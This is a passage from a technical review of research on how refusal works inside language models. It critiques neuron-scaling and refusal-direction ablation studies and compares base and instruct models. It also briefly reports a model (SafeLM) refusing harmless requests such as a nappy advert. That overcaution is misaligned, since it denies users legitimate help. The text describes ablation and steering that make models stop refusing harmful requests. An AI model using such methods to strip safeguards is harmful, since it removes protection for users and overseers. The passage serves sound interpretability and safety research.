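In Llama-3.1-8B, the dose can rise to almost three times the level that triggers refusal before the text collapses. In Gemma-3-4B, the text collapses at a lower dose than the one needed to trigger refusal, so there is no usable range.

Individual neurons can differ a lot from these averages. The budget accounts for only 40% of the variation in collapse dose among the Llama neurons. The four Qwen models had average collapse points between 1.37 and 1.65, close to Llama's.

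Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream, whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. An intervention that is small compared with the whole stream can still overwhelm the other dimensions. Gemma-3 also normalises each MLP block's output before adding it to the stream. The alignment never exceeded 0.19 however far Liu raised a single refusal neuron's activation, and the text stayed coherent. A multiplier would meet the same limit because it also changes activations. Herring and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen models, so their results may not apply to Gemma.

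### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

The rule is hard to test on refusal because someone has to judge both whether a reply is a refusal and whether it makes sense. In Liu's clearest example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B can make the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. Given "3 + 4 =", the model writes "3 × 4 = 12". Liu could check these answers by exact match, which requires neither judgement.

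At low doses the model added correctly. At an alignment of about 0.3 it switched to multiplication, and its products stayed correct until the text began to break down at around 0.75. The estimated ceiling is 0.84. On the budget scale, the switch happens at about g = 0.3 and the breakdown at about g = 1.5.

Ten randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, with a matched intervention budget, never caused the switch. The control neuron caused it even when the prompt included worked examples of addition. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the switch.

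The switch also takes time. The product never appeared within the first six tokens of the reply, and strengthening the intervention didn't make it appear sooner. A test of only the next token would have missed this neuron's effect.

### Applying the dose scale to silencing and doubling

Liu uses the dose framework to explain why CNA preserved text quality and strong steering with CAA did not. Liu argues that silencing neurons is a small dose, while strong steering exceeds the ceiling. This is plausible, but Liu didn't measure the doses in Herring and colleagues' experiments. The framework also doesn't explain the difference between m = 0 and m = 2, which are changes of the same size.

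The alignment scale does offer a possible explanation, if it also holds for many neurons at once. Suppose the selected neurons' combined contribution at one layer is 0.8 times as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. The three multipliers then give:

m = 0: g = 0, alignment 0

m = 1: g = 0.8, alignment 0.62

m = 2: g = 1.6, alignment 0.85

Silencing and doubling move the stream by the same distance, but silencing moves it away from the ceiling, while doubling could push it past Llama-3.1-8B's ceiling of 0.83. Whether it does depends on how much the selected neurons contribute, which Herring and colleagues don't report. A low ceiling probably didn't cause Qwen2.5-3B to repeat itself, because Liu found that this model collapses at g = 1.62 on average, above Llama-3.1-8B's ceiling. The explanation would instead have to be a larger contribution from its selected neurons.

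The sign of a dose also matters in Liu's data. Of 15 refusal neurons that Liu examined in both directions, ten had one direction that made the output collapse without changing refusal. A researcher who tested only that direction would conclude that the neuron only disrupts the output.

### Forecasts for 15 neurons

Liu tested whether the thresholds are predictable mainly on those 15 neurons, which came from five models, and recorded a forecast for each neuron before intervening. Liu calculated the forecast ceiling from the model's weights, one run of the model on ordinary text, and a correction for the model family. The forecast trigger was a typical value for refusal, 0.45 in nearly every case.

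The ceiling forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For neurons in the first 80% of the layers, the error was about 0.07. The triggers were much less predictable, ranging from 0.22 to 0.70 where Liu could measure them.

Liu also forecast whether each of the 15 neurons would have a usable range, and was right about 11. Ten of them had one, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 10 times. With so few neurons, one extra correct forecast doesn't show that the method is better than guessing "yes", and Liu treats the ceiling error as the main result. The framework is fairly good at predicting when an intervention will break a model, but there is little evidence yet that it can predict which neurons control refusal.

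The rule is also hard to disprove, because if a neuron has no effect on refusal at any coherent dose, Liu classes it as having no reachable trigger and doesn't count it against the rule. Liu set this criterion in advance.

### Interventions that come too late

Two of the four wrong predictions were about neurons near the end of Qwen models, at 89% and 94% of the network's depth. Liu expected both to have a usable range, but neither affected refusal at any dose that left the text coherent. Liu attributes this to there being too few layers left to turn the change into different behaviour. The output vectors of the refusal neurons Liu checked barely overlap with the direction that separates refusing from complying, so those neurons depend on later layers to affect refusal.

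This casts some doubt on the idea of a refusal gate in the final 10% of layers. The neuron at 94% depth had only one layer after it. Intervening on hundreds of such neurons together could still remove a stock refusal where intervening on one has no effect, but perhaps only by changing the choice of words. The minority of CNA's neurons in earlier layers might also be responsible for much of the effect. Herring and colleagues silenced all the selected neurons together, so their refusal rates can't separate these possibilities. Silencing the late neurons and the earlier ones in separate runs would show how much each group contributes.

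Some late neurons can affect refusal, however. Liu also wrongly dismissed a neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, because a large fixed change to its activation had produced only nonsense. Smaller changes in one of the two directions produced fluent replies that weren't refusals.

Trying to increase refusal near the output causes similar problems. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break the residual stream down into thousands of directions called features. For each refusal-related feature, they looked for the smallest added amount that would raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

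In Gemma-2-2B, 12% of the features failed to reach that target at 77% of the network's depth, and 27% failed at 85% depth. At 92% depth, so much of the output collapsed that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis. In Gemma-2-9B, the failure rate rose from 3% at 48% depth to 46% at 86% depth.

Later features may need a larger push partly because the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so the same addition is a smaller fraction of it in a later layer. That wouldn't explain the collapse at 92%, since a larger residual stream should also make the text harder to disrupt. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught only 57.5% of them, so the drawbacks of steering are probably smaller than they report.

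### Fluent replies without usable content

Even a dose within the usable range may not make a model helpful. Liu tested six refusal neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on 24 harmful requests each. Liu first counted the fluent replies that didn't refuse, and separately counted only the replies that stayed on the task and contained specific, usable information.

The two scores often differed. With one neuron, 62% of the replies were fluent non-refusals, but none had usable content, however long Liu let the model write. With a second neuron, 62% were again fluent non-refusals, and 17% had usable content. Only three of the six neurons reached high rates of usable content. In the three Qwen models, the neurons produced no usable content, and some apparent successes changed only the reply's opening words.

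In the Llama replies that did become usable, the useful content generally took around 100 tokens to appear, long after it was clear that the model had not refused. A classifier applied only to the opening of a reply would count these replies as compliance before they contained anything useful, and would also count replies that never became useful.

This fits the small rise in StrongREJECT scores that Herring and colleagues found in Llama models, but not the 31% average rise they found in Qwen models, since Liu found usable content only in Llama. The studies used different judges. Liu also changed one neuron at a time, while CNA changes a thousandth of them, so changing a group of neurons may produce usable content in Qwen even if changing a single neuron can't.

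### Why editing the last layer does too little or too much

After the last layer, a model only normalises the residual stream and converts it into a score for each possible next token. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, used this to work out exactly what happens when a researcher removes a refusal direction at that point. If h is the stream, u the direction scaled to length one and d the number of dimensions, the model picks the token with the highest value of:

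original score − √d × cos(h, u) × f

Here f is a fixed list of numbers, one for each token, giving the direction u's effect on that token's score. The intervention therefore always shifts the tokens' scores in the same proportions, and the prompt affects only the strength and sign of the shift, through the cosine. This formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's reply on 96.1% of prompts.

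Last-layer states cluster around a direction shared by almost every prompt, harmful or not. If the refusal direction overlaps with this shared direction, the cosine between the refusal direction and the last-layer state is far from zero even on harmless prompts, so removing the refusal direction changes ordinary replies. The overlap also leaves less of the refusal direction to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which weakens the intended effect.

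Among the eight instruct models that Dang and Ngo tested, Llama-3.2-3B still opened 86% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal after the intervention, and Gemma-2-9B collapsed into repetition on half of its prompts. To predict collapse, Dang and Ngo divided how much the shift varies across tokens by how much the model's own scores vary. When this ratio exceeds 1, the shift outweighs the model's own scores and the same few tokens score highest at every step. The ratio was 1.03 in the model that collapsed and at most 0.90 in every other case. Because only one model exceeded 1, the exact threshold is uncertain.

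Similar algebra applies to any of CNA's neurons in the last layer. Silencing them and doubling them shift the token scores in exactly opposite ways, apart from an overall scaling that doesn't affect which token ranks first. The effects on the output could still differ. If these neurons raise the scores of refusal words, silencing them lets other words rank first, while doubling them further raises the scores of words that already ranked first, which might cause repetition. This is again a hypothesis, and removal isn't always safer. When Dang and Ngo amplified the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B by the same amount, 31% of outputs collapsed, fewer than when they removed it.

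A last-layer edit is also limited because no later layer processes the edited state, so the edit can affect the rest of the reply only through the words it causes the model to choose. A modified direction did stop Gemma-2-9B from opening with a refusal, but 116 of 240 replies still went on to deflect the request. The same kind of edit hardly changed the emotional tone of a text, which depends on many words, not just the first few. Last-layer edits can therefore remove the start of a refusal without changing whatever makes the model decline.

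Collapsed text also distorts safety scores. Dang and Ngo gave two standard safety classifiers the same 120 degenerate outputs from Gemma-2-9B. One classified 1.7% of them as harmful and the other 98.3%. An intervention that only broke the model could therefore look like a highly effective defence or a highly effective attack, depending on the classifier.

The same experiments add to the doubts about MMLU as a test for damage. None of Dang and Ngo's last-layer edits changed a model's MMLU score by more than 0.7 percentage points, yet one of them substantially changed 88% of Gemma-2-2B's replies to harmless prompts. Most of the changed replies were no worse than the originals.

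## The same test on base models

Herring and colleagues also ran CNA on the eight matching base models to find out whether fine-tuning builds refusal from scratch or adapts something that pretraining had already produced. They selected a new set of neurons in each base model, then scaled them as they had in the instruct models.

In base models, the neurons selected for distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts again lay in the late layers, but scaling them changed only the wording or topic of the text. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the neurons' function (what happens when a researcher scales them) but not the structure (where in the network they lie).

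On this account, base models may recognise harmful requests and sometimes refuse them, but their refusals don't causally depend on the late neurons that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Nous Research describes alignment training as connecting this existing structure to a gate.

### Layers before and after fine-tuning

Herring and colleagues give layer counts for two of the eight pairs. The table shows the share of the 200 top-ranked neurons that lie in the final three layers, for refusal and for the two unrelated contrasts they used as comparisons.

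| Contrast | Llama-3.2-1B base | Llama-3.2-1B instruct | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen2.5-3B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 82.0% | 87.0% | 72.5% | 58.0% |
| Capital cities | 89.0% | 86.5% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 80.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

If the neurons were spread evenly across layers, the final three layers would hold 19% of them in the Llama model and 8% in the Qwen model. The actual shares are all far higher, so the neurons are concentrated in the late layers both before and after fine-tuning.

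Herring and colleagues describe the pattern as identical in base models, which is too strong for Qwen2.5-3B. The number of its refusal neurons in the final three layers fell from 145 before fine-tuning to 116 after, the largest change in the table. If fine-tuning had built a gate in those layers, the number would more likely have risen.

The other two rows are a bigger problem for the argument. In both base and instruct models, neurons for capitals and grammar lie about as late as neurons for refusal, so a base model with no specific mechanism for harmful requests could show the same pattern.

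CNA also can't come back empty-handed. It ranks all the neurons and keeps those at the top, so it would return a full list even from a model that couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With only 16 prompts, some neurons will look convincing by luck. If a neuron's activation has nothing to do with harm, the probability that all eight harmful prompts score above all eight harmless ones, or all below, is 2 in 12,870. According to the model list in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), each layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 MLP neurons. Its 16 layers therefore have 131,072, which gives:

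131,072 × 2 / 12,870 ≈ 20 neurons

We would expect about 20 neurons to separate the two lists perfectly by chance. To show that a base model really distinguishes them, we would need either the sizes of the differences or a test on new prompts. Herring and colleagues say the differences are comparable in base and instruct models, but don't report their sizes.

### How many neurons the two models share

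Two models can have their discriminating neurons in the same layers without having the same neurons, so Herring and colleagues counted how many of the top 200 refusal neurons appear in both the base and the instruct list. The lists share 17 neurons (8.5%) for Llama-3.2-1B and 28 (14%) for Qwen2.5-3B.

These numbers are small, but much larger than chance would produce. If both lists were random draws from a network of N neurons, the expected overlap would be:

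expected overlap = 200 × 200 / N

Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 396,288 in total. The expected overlap is therefore 0.3 neurons for the Llama model and 0.1 for the Qwen model.

That comparison is a little unfair, because two lists concentrated in the final layers will share more neurons by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, 164 of the base neurons and 174 of the instruct neurons are among the 24,576 in the final three layers, so the expected overlap there is 164 × 174 / 24,576, or about 1.2. For Qwen2.5-3B, it is 0.5. Even if every neuron on both lists were in the same layer, chance would produce only 4.9 shared neurons in the Llama model and 3.6 in the Qwen model.

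Some neurons stay on the list after fine-tuning, but most of the instruct model's list is new. Herring and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that fine-tuning replaces the circuit and preserves only its concentration in late layers. It is therefore misleading to describe fine-tuning as turning an existing structure into a gate.

The neuron lists for other tasks also change between the base and instruct models. For capitals, the two lists share 29 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 58 in Qwen2.5-3B. For subject-verb agreement, they share 39 and 24, respectively. The refusal list changed the most in Llama-3.2-1B, but in Qwen2.5-3B the agreement list changed slightly more.

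It is also unclear why the overlap exceeds chance. The shared neurons might carry information about harm in both models, or they might have large, variable activations that put them near the top of any ranking. CNA's filter removes neurons that are among the most active on at least 80% of varied prompts, but it would keep a neuron that is highly active on half of them. Comparing the base model's refusal list with the instruct model's capitals list would help distinguish these explanations. If those two lists also shared about 20 neurons, the overlap would have little to do with refusal.

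On the other hand, the low overlap may exaggerate how much fine-tuning changed. A neuron that drops from 150th place to 250th counts as replaced, even if it behaves almost as before. Small prompt lists make such shifts in rank more likely, and Herring and colleagues don't report how much the selection of neurons changes with different prompts in the same model. More data can make a selection very stable. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated their training with five random seeds and found more than 95% overlap between the resulting sets of neurons. They used around 40,000 activations for each neuron, while CNA's short lists provide 16.

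CNA reads activations only at the last token of the prompt, so it could also miss neurons that the base and instruct models share. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found particular neurons that were already active on harmful words in most of the Qwen3 base models they examined. Fine-tuning had moved the activity of these neurons to the point where the reply begins. CNA could miss such a neuron in the base model and find it in the instruct model, which would make the neuron look new when only the timing of its activity had changed.

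### Whether scaling the neurons affects refusal in base models

Herring and colleagues illustrate a content shift with the same lock-picking question they used for the instruct models, and neither base model refused it in any condition. The unaltered Llama-3.2-1B base model just repeated the question. It began to describe lock picking as a skill when its selected neurons were silenced, and to explain how to open a padlock when they were doubled. Across the same three conditions, the Qwen2.5-3B base model started a story about a locked door, then a definition, then another question.

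Each setting has only one output, and two runs of an unaltered base model can also differ this much if the model samples its words at random. The Llama result is an odd example of a mere shift in content, because going from repeating a question to answering it is a change in behaviour, even if unrelated to refusal.

The refusal counts are more informative. Herring and colleagues' percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 99 prompts, so the table below gives them as counts. The instruct figures differ from those quoted earlier because they come from a separate run, in which the researchers selected neurons using the lists of eight prompts. They report using lists of 100 for the earlier figures.

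| Model | Base, m = 1 | Base, m = 0 | Instruct, m = 1 | Instruct, m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0 | 43 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 8 | 57 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 2 | 88 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 3 | 72 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 3 | 96 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 | 11 | 92 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 16 | 82 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35 | 21 | 65 | 5 |
| Total | 96 | 64 | 595 | 141 |

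Four of the base models refused five prompts or fewer, so there were almost no refusals to remove by silencing their neurons. We therefore can't tell from these models whether the neurons are necessary for refusal.

Some of the larger base models refuse often enough to test, possibly because their pretraining text included replies from chat assistants. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate fell from 35.4% to 21.2%, a 40% relative drop. Llama-3.1-70B's refusals fell from 12 to three. If the runs are treated as independent samples, each drop is between 2 and 2.5 standard errors, so neither is likely to be pure noise.

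Across all eight models, silencing removed a third of the refusals in base models and about three quarters in instruct models. That is a real difference, but it doesn't support Herring and colleagues' statement that the technique doesn't change refusal in base models. Nous Research's statement that base models show little behavioural change is closer to the data.

The fall in Qwen2.5-72B could mean that the base model has a weak gate, with part of the function already present before fine-tuning. But without a control using random neurons, it could also mean that silencing any 0.1% of late neurons removes some stock phrases.

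Amplification would be a better test in base models than in instruct models. A base model that refuses 2% of harmful requests has plenty of room to refuse more, so if amplifying the neurons twofold left the rate at 2%, that would be good evidence that they can't cause refusal at that strength. Herring and colleagues report amplification in base models only for the lock-picking question.

After silencing, the base models also had lower repetition-based quality scores, between 0.66 and 0.96, compared with at least 0.97 for the instruct models. The researchers give no scores for the unaltered base models, so we can't tell whether silencing made the text more repetitive. Llama-3.2-1B repeated itself on the lock-picking question even without silencing, so its low score may be normal for that model. CNA's advantage over CAA also disappeared in two of the base models. In Llama-3.2-1B, CNA scored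 0.658 and CAA 0.697, and in Llama-3.1-8B both scored 0.729.

### The missing swap

Herring and colleagues steered each model using its own list of neurons, so their comparison changes both the neurons and the network around them. If scaling has less effect in a base model, the list may contain the wrong neurons, or it may contain the right ones but the network doesn't yet use them to refuse.

Silencing the base model's list of neurons in the instruct model would help to separate these explanations. If refusal fell about as far as it does with the instruct model's own list, fine-tuning would have given existing neurons a new function, as Herring and colleagues propose. If refusal hardly changed, the gate would consist mainly of neurons that CNA didn't select before fine-tuning. Researchers could also silence just the 17 neurons that the two Llama-3.2-1B lists share, then just the 183 found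 only in the instruct model's list, and compare each result with the effect of silencing a random set of the same size.

In a second kind of swap, researchers would run both models on the same harmful request and replace the selected neurons' activations in the base model with those from the instruct model. If the base model then refused, it would already be able to turn that activity into a refusal, and fine-tuning would only have changed when the neurons become active. Copying in the other direction would test whether the instruct model stops refusing when those neurons behave as they did before fine-tuning.

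A failed copy would need more care, because fine-tuning can change a neuron's output vector as well as its activation. In an invented example, a neuron contributes its activation times the overlap between its output vector and a refusal direction, and the model refuses when this contribution reaches 1:

base model: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

instruct model: 4 × 0.5 = 2

instruct activation in base model: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4

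Copying the activation alone doesn't make the base model refuse, but copying the neuron's whole contribution of 2 does, which would show that fine-tuning had changed the output vector. If copying the whole contribution also failed, the difference would lie in later layers or in other parts of the network that the refusal needs. Copies into base models can also fail for unrelated reasons. In the experiments with facts described earlier, Du and colleagues found that base models often couldn't use states copied from instruct models. A successful copy would therefore be stronger evidence than a failed one.

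### Swaps in other experiments

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, copied whole layers between the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The test used 80 pairs of replies from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the model favoured the preferred reply:

margin = log p(preferred reply) − log p(rejected reply)

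Copying the instruct model's activations into the base model raised this margin mainly when done in the middle layers, and had little effect in late layers. Herring and colleagues cite this study as earlier evidence of safety-related signals in late layers, but its main finding concerns the middle layers.

Chaudhury's experiment is at most weak evidence against a late gate, because it covers one pair of models and measures preferences between ready-made replies, many of which have nothing to do with refusal. The result for the last layer is also hard to interpret. If Chaudhury replaced the whole residual stream there, the base model's output should have become nearly the same as the instruct model's. A small effect would then mean that the two models had similar margins to begin with, so we could learn little from it about what late layers do.

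Chen and colleagues came much closer to the missing experiment by swapping neuron activations between models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations, then on pairs of safer and less safe replies. They compared activations before and after the second stage and selected the 20,000 neurons that changed most as safety neurons, roughly 3% to 6% of each model's neurons. At every step of a reply, they ran the safety-tuned model on the text so far and copied those neurons' activations into the original base model, which then chose the next word.

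A separate model scored the safety of the replies, with lower scores for safer text. On one set of test questions, the swap lowered Llama-2-7B's average score from 2.2 to −7.2, closing 67% of the gap to the safety-tuned model, which scored −11.8. It closed 66% of the gap for Mistral and 63% for Gemma. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect.

Chen and colleagues left all the original weights unchanged during fine-tuning and trained only a scaling factor for each neuron. These factors work like CNA's multiplier, except that CNA uses the same one for all the selected neurons. All the difference between the base model and the safety-tuned model therefore came from scaling. The tuned Llama model was nearly as safe as Meta's own chat version, which scored −13.97. So a base model's neurons can produce much safer text when their activations are scaled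 in the right combination. CNA didn't produce a refusal with its single multiplier, but that doesn't show that the selected neurons can't play a role in refusal.

The same choice limits what the experiment can show about ordinary instruct models. Developers usually change the weights themselves, which can change the neurons' output vectors, but Chen and colleagues' design keeps those vectors fixed. They also swapped a share of neurons 29 to 57 times as large as the share CNA selects, and a safer reply isn't necessarily a refusal. Repeating the swap with CNA's neurons in the Llama and Qwen pairs, and counting refusals, would test Herring and colleagues' claim directly.

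## Base models that already refuse

Researchers have tried swaps like these with refusal directions instead of neurons. Their results show that some base models can already refuse, and that fine-tuning changes the refusal mechanism more in some models than in others.

### The chat model's direction in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or uses one that already exists. They took the direction from each of four chat models, then ran the matching base models on samples of 128 harmful and harmless instructions. They measured the cosine similarity between the base model's residual stream at the last token and the chat model's direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning repurposes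 it for refusal.

This is evidence only that the direction distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues didn't add the direction to a base model or remove it from one, so they couldn't tell whether it affects what a base model writes. They also stated that base models don't refuse harmful requests, but they gave the base models only an instruction and a line break, with nothing to suggest that an assistant was about to reply.

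### Refusals before fine-tuning

Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models do refuse harmful requests. They tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B alongside their chat versions (Vicuna, in LLaMA 1's case). They formatted each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests as a conversation with user and assistant labels, then had the model write the assistant's reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock refusal phrase. Du and colleagues later extended this work.

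On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately. The researchers also read replies and expected the phrase search to miss some refusals.

They then computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions in each base model and in its chat version, and applied both directions to the base model. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but it also made the base models refuse harmless requests. The chat model's direction worked in all three base models, so their later layers could already turn that signal into a refusal.

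Removing the direction had less consistent effects across models. In Qwen and Gemma, removing either version almost eliminated the base model's refusals, so the direction passed the tests of both necessity and sufficiency before fine-tuning. In LLaMA 1, removing either version made little difference. Vicuna stopped refusing when the researchers removed its own direction, but not when they removed LLaMA 1's. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma and added a different one in LLaMA 1.

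Kissane and colleagues warned against relying on the exact refusal rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output. LLaMA 1 was a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, which might explain why it was harder to steer.

### Why a base model would refuse

One possible source of these refusals is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, so their pretraining text may well have included ChatGPT's refusals, and many of their own refusals read like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1, whose web text dates from before ChatGPT's release, still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without ChatGPT transcripts. Transcripts may still explain why Vicuna's refusals were long and moralising, while LLaMA 1's were often short and blunt.

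Critics of the experiment also questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were really base models. According to its report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, Alibaba used Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Alibaba also mixed in examples of instructions and responses, as it had for earlier Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If filtering removes many passages in which someone agrees to a harmful request, the model becomes more likely to continue such a request with a refusal.

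Qwen's behaviour fits this account. The base model handled its chat version's conversation format well, whereas Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the labels. But Alibaba hasn't said exactly what Qwen 1.5 was trained on, and neither company's choices can explain LLaMA 1's refusals.

A simpler explanation is that the base model is predicting the next words. When someone in a conversation asks an assistant for help with a crime, a refusal is a reasonable prediction. The same model might predict fewer refusals from a character labelled "henchman". People also often write online that they can't help with something because they don't know how.

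That last tendency would explain what Kissane and colleagues called incompetent refusals. When they steered LLaMA 1 with its own direction, it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. These replies decline the request for reasons other than harm.

A follow-up test used Pythia 12B, a model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. When the prompt had only plain labels for the user and the assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the prompt opened with Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, Pythia refused 100% of them, although the introduction doesn't mention safety.

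Changing the prompt therefore took the same network from rarely refusing to always refusing. It's less clear how much this depended on the requests being harmful. Many of the new refusals were incompetent, and a model that answered every request by saying it didn't understand would also score 100%. Running the same prompt on harmless requests would settle this.

Of these explanations, only prediction applies to LLaMA 1 and Pythia. Transcripts, filtering and synthetic data may still make refusals more common or more polished in later models, but the comparisons can't separate these effects because the models also differ in size and ability.

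### Refusals added to pretraining on purpose

Researchers can test the effect of pretraining data more directly by changing the data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset called RefuseWeb, made from web pages with the worst harm ratings. Language models rewrote each page as a conversation in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines with a short explanation. Pretraining on this text exposes a model to refusals in chat format before fine-tuning begins.

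*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested two versions of a related method, which builds regular reflections on safety into pretraining. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, but only 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against models pretrained with the two versions. None of the three models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the difference came from pretraining.

A lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. The same problem affects figures for OLMo, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, which publishes checkpoints from different stages of training. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the OLMo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests in the SORRY-Bench test, compared with 3.9% for the final instruct model. The base model didn't necessarily refuse the other 61%, since some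 of those replies may have been irrelevant or incoherent.

Safety data in pretraining can also cause unwanted refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* gives two examples from SafeLM, a model from the earlier project. The model refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and to design an advertisement for nappies, because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products.

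### How fine-tuning changes the direction

Kissane and colleagues mostly transferred refusal directions into base models. Du and colleagues tested whether a base model's direction also works after fine-tuning. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's instruct version, then repeated the test on the Qwen and Gemma pairs. The table shows refusal rates when they removed a direction on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones.

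| Fine-tuned model | Intervention | Unaltered | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised only | Removed, harmful | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama, supervised only | Added, harmless | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama Instruct | Removed, harmful | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama Instruct | Added, harmless | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | Removed, harmful | 85% | 4% | 13% |
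| Qwen 1.5 Chat | Added, harmless | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 Chat | Removed, harmful | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 Chat | Added, harmless | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. They include Qwen in this conclusion, but removing the base model's direction cut Qwen's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the fine-tuned model's own direction did. This result is consistent with Kissane and colleagues' view that the Qwen base and chat models share a mechanism.

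The supervised Llama model is another exception. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning made the model unusually likely to refuse, and that later preference training reduced this tendency in the instruct version. But different developers trained the two versions on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

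Du and colleagues also found very low cosine similarity between the Llama base direction and the direction from each fine-tuned version. Part of the difference could come from the choice of token, since different tokens can carry different information even within one model. All three directions came from the same layer, but they took the base direction from the fourth-last token of the prompt and the instruct direction from the last.

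Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the same similarity more thoroughly in OLMo-3-7B in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. The cosine between the base and instruct directions was 0.155, which is low but about twice the 95th percentile for comparison directions (0.070). Noise can't explain the low figure, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical.

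The base direction didn't move towards the instruct direction late in pretraining either. Over 13 checkpoints, its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its similarity to the instruct direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the refusal gate is mostly new, with a weak precursor in the base model.

Reblitz-Richardson also tracked a set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. Between the base model and the supervised version, the similarity of these directions fell to 0.757, compared with 0.155 for the gate, which shows that fine-tuning changed the refusal direction far more than the moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the gate's 0.155 with a similarity of 0.999 for the moral directions, but this is a less fair comparison because the 0.999 was measured between stages of pretraining.

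A low cosine is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' appendix. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a base model has length 10 and a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's direction. Harmful prompts then sit, on average, 10 × 0.155 = 1.55 units further along that direction. If prompts of the same kind vary by only a few tenths of a unit along it, the chat direction separates the two groups well, even though most of the base model's difference points elsewhere.

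Cosines also don't measure what a direction does. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, intervened on OLMo-2 1B, an earlier and smaller model, at five stages of training. The base model rarely refused the 60 harmful prompts, and removing its direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusals.

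This shows when refusal became common in that model. But as with the smaller Llama base models, there were too few refusals for removing a direction to be a useful test, and Labunets didn't add a direction to see whether the base model could refuse. The checkpoints also differ in their data and training objectives, so controlled comparisons like those in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* are better for judging individual training methods.

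### Why transfer can work in only one direction

If fine-tuning keeps the base model's refusal signal and adds a new one, the chat model's refusal direction contains both signals, while the base model's contains only the old one. The chat direction can then work in the base model even though the base direction fails in the chat model.

In an invented example, the base model refuses when the old signal is above 1.5, regardless of the new signal. The chat model refuses when the two signals add up to more than 2.5. On harmful prompts, the old and new signals are (2, 0) in the base model and (3, 3) in the chat model. Both signals are zero on harmless prompts, so these pairs are also the two models' refusal directions.

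| Model and prompt | Intervention | Old signal | New signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, harmful | None | 2 | 0 | refuses |
| Base, harmful | Remove chat direction | 1 | −1 | answers |
| Base, harmless | Add chat direction | 3 | 3 | refuses |
| Chat, harmful | None | 3 | 3 | refuses |
| Chat, harmful | Remove base direction | 0 | 3 | refuses |
| Chat, harmless | Add base direction | 2 | 0 | answers |

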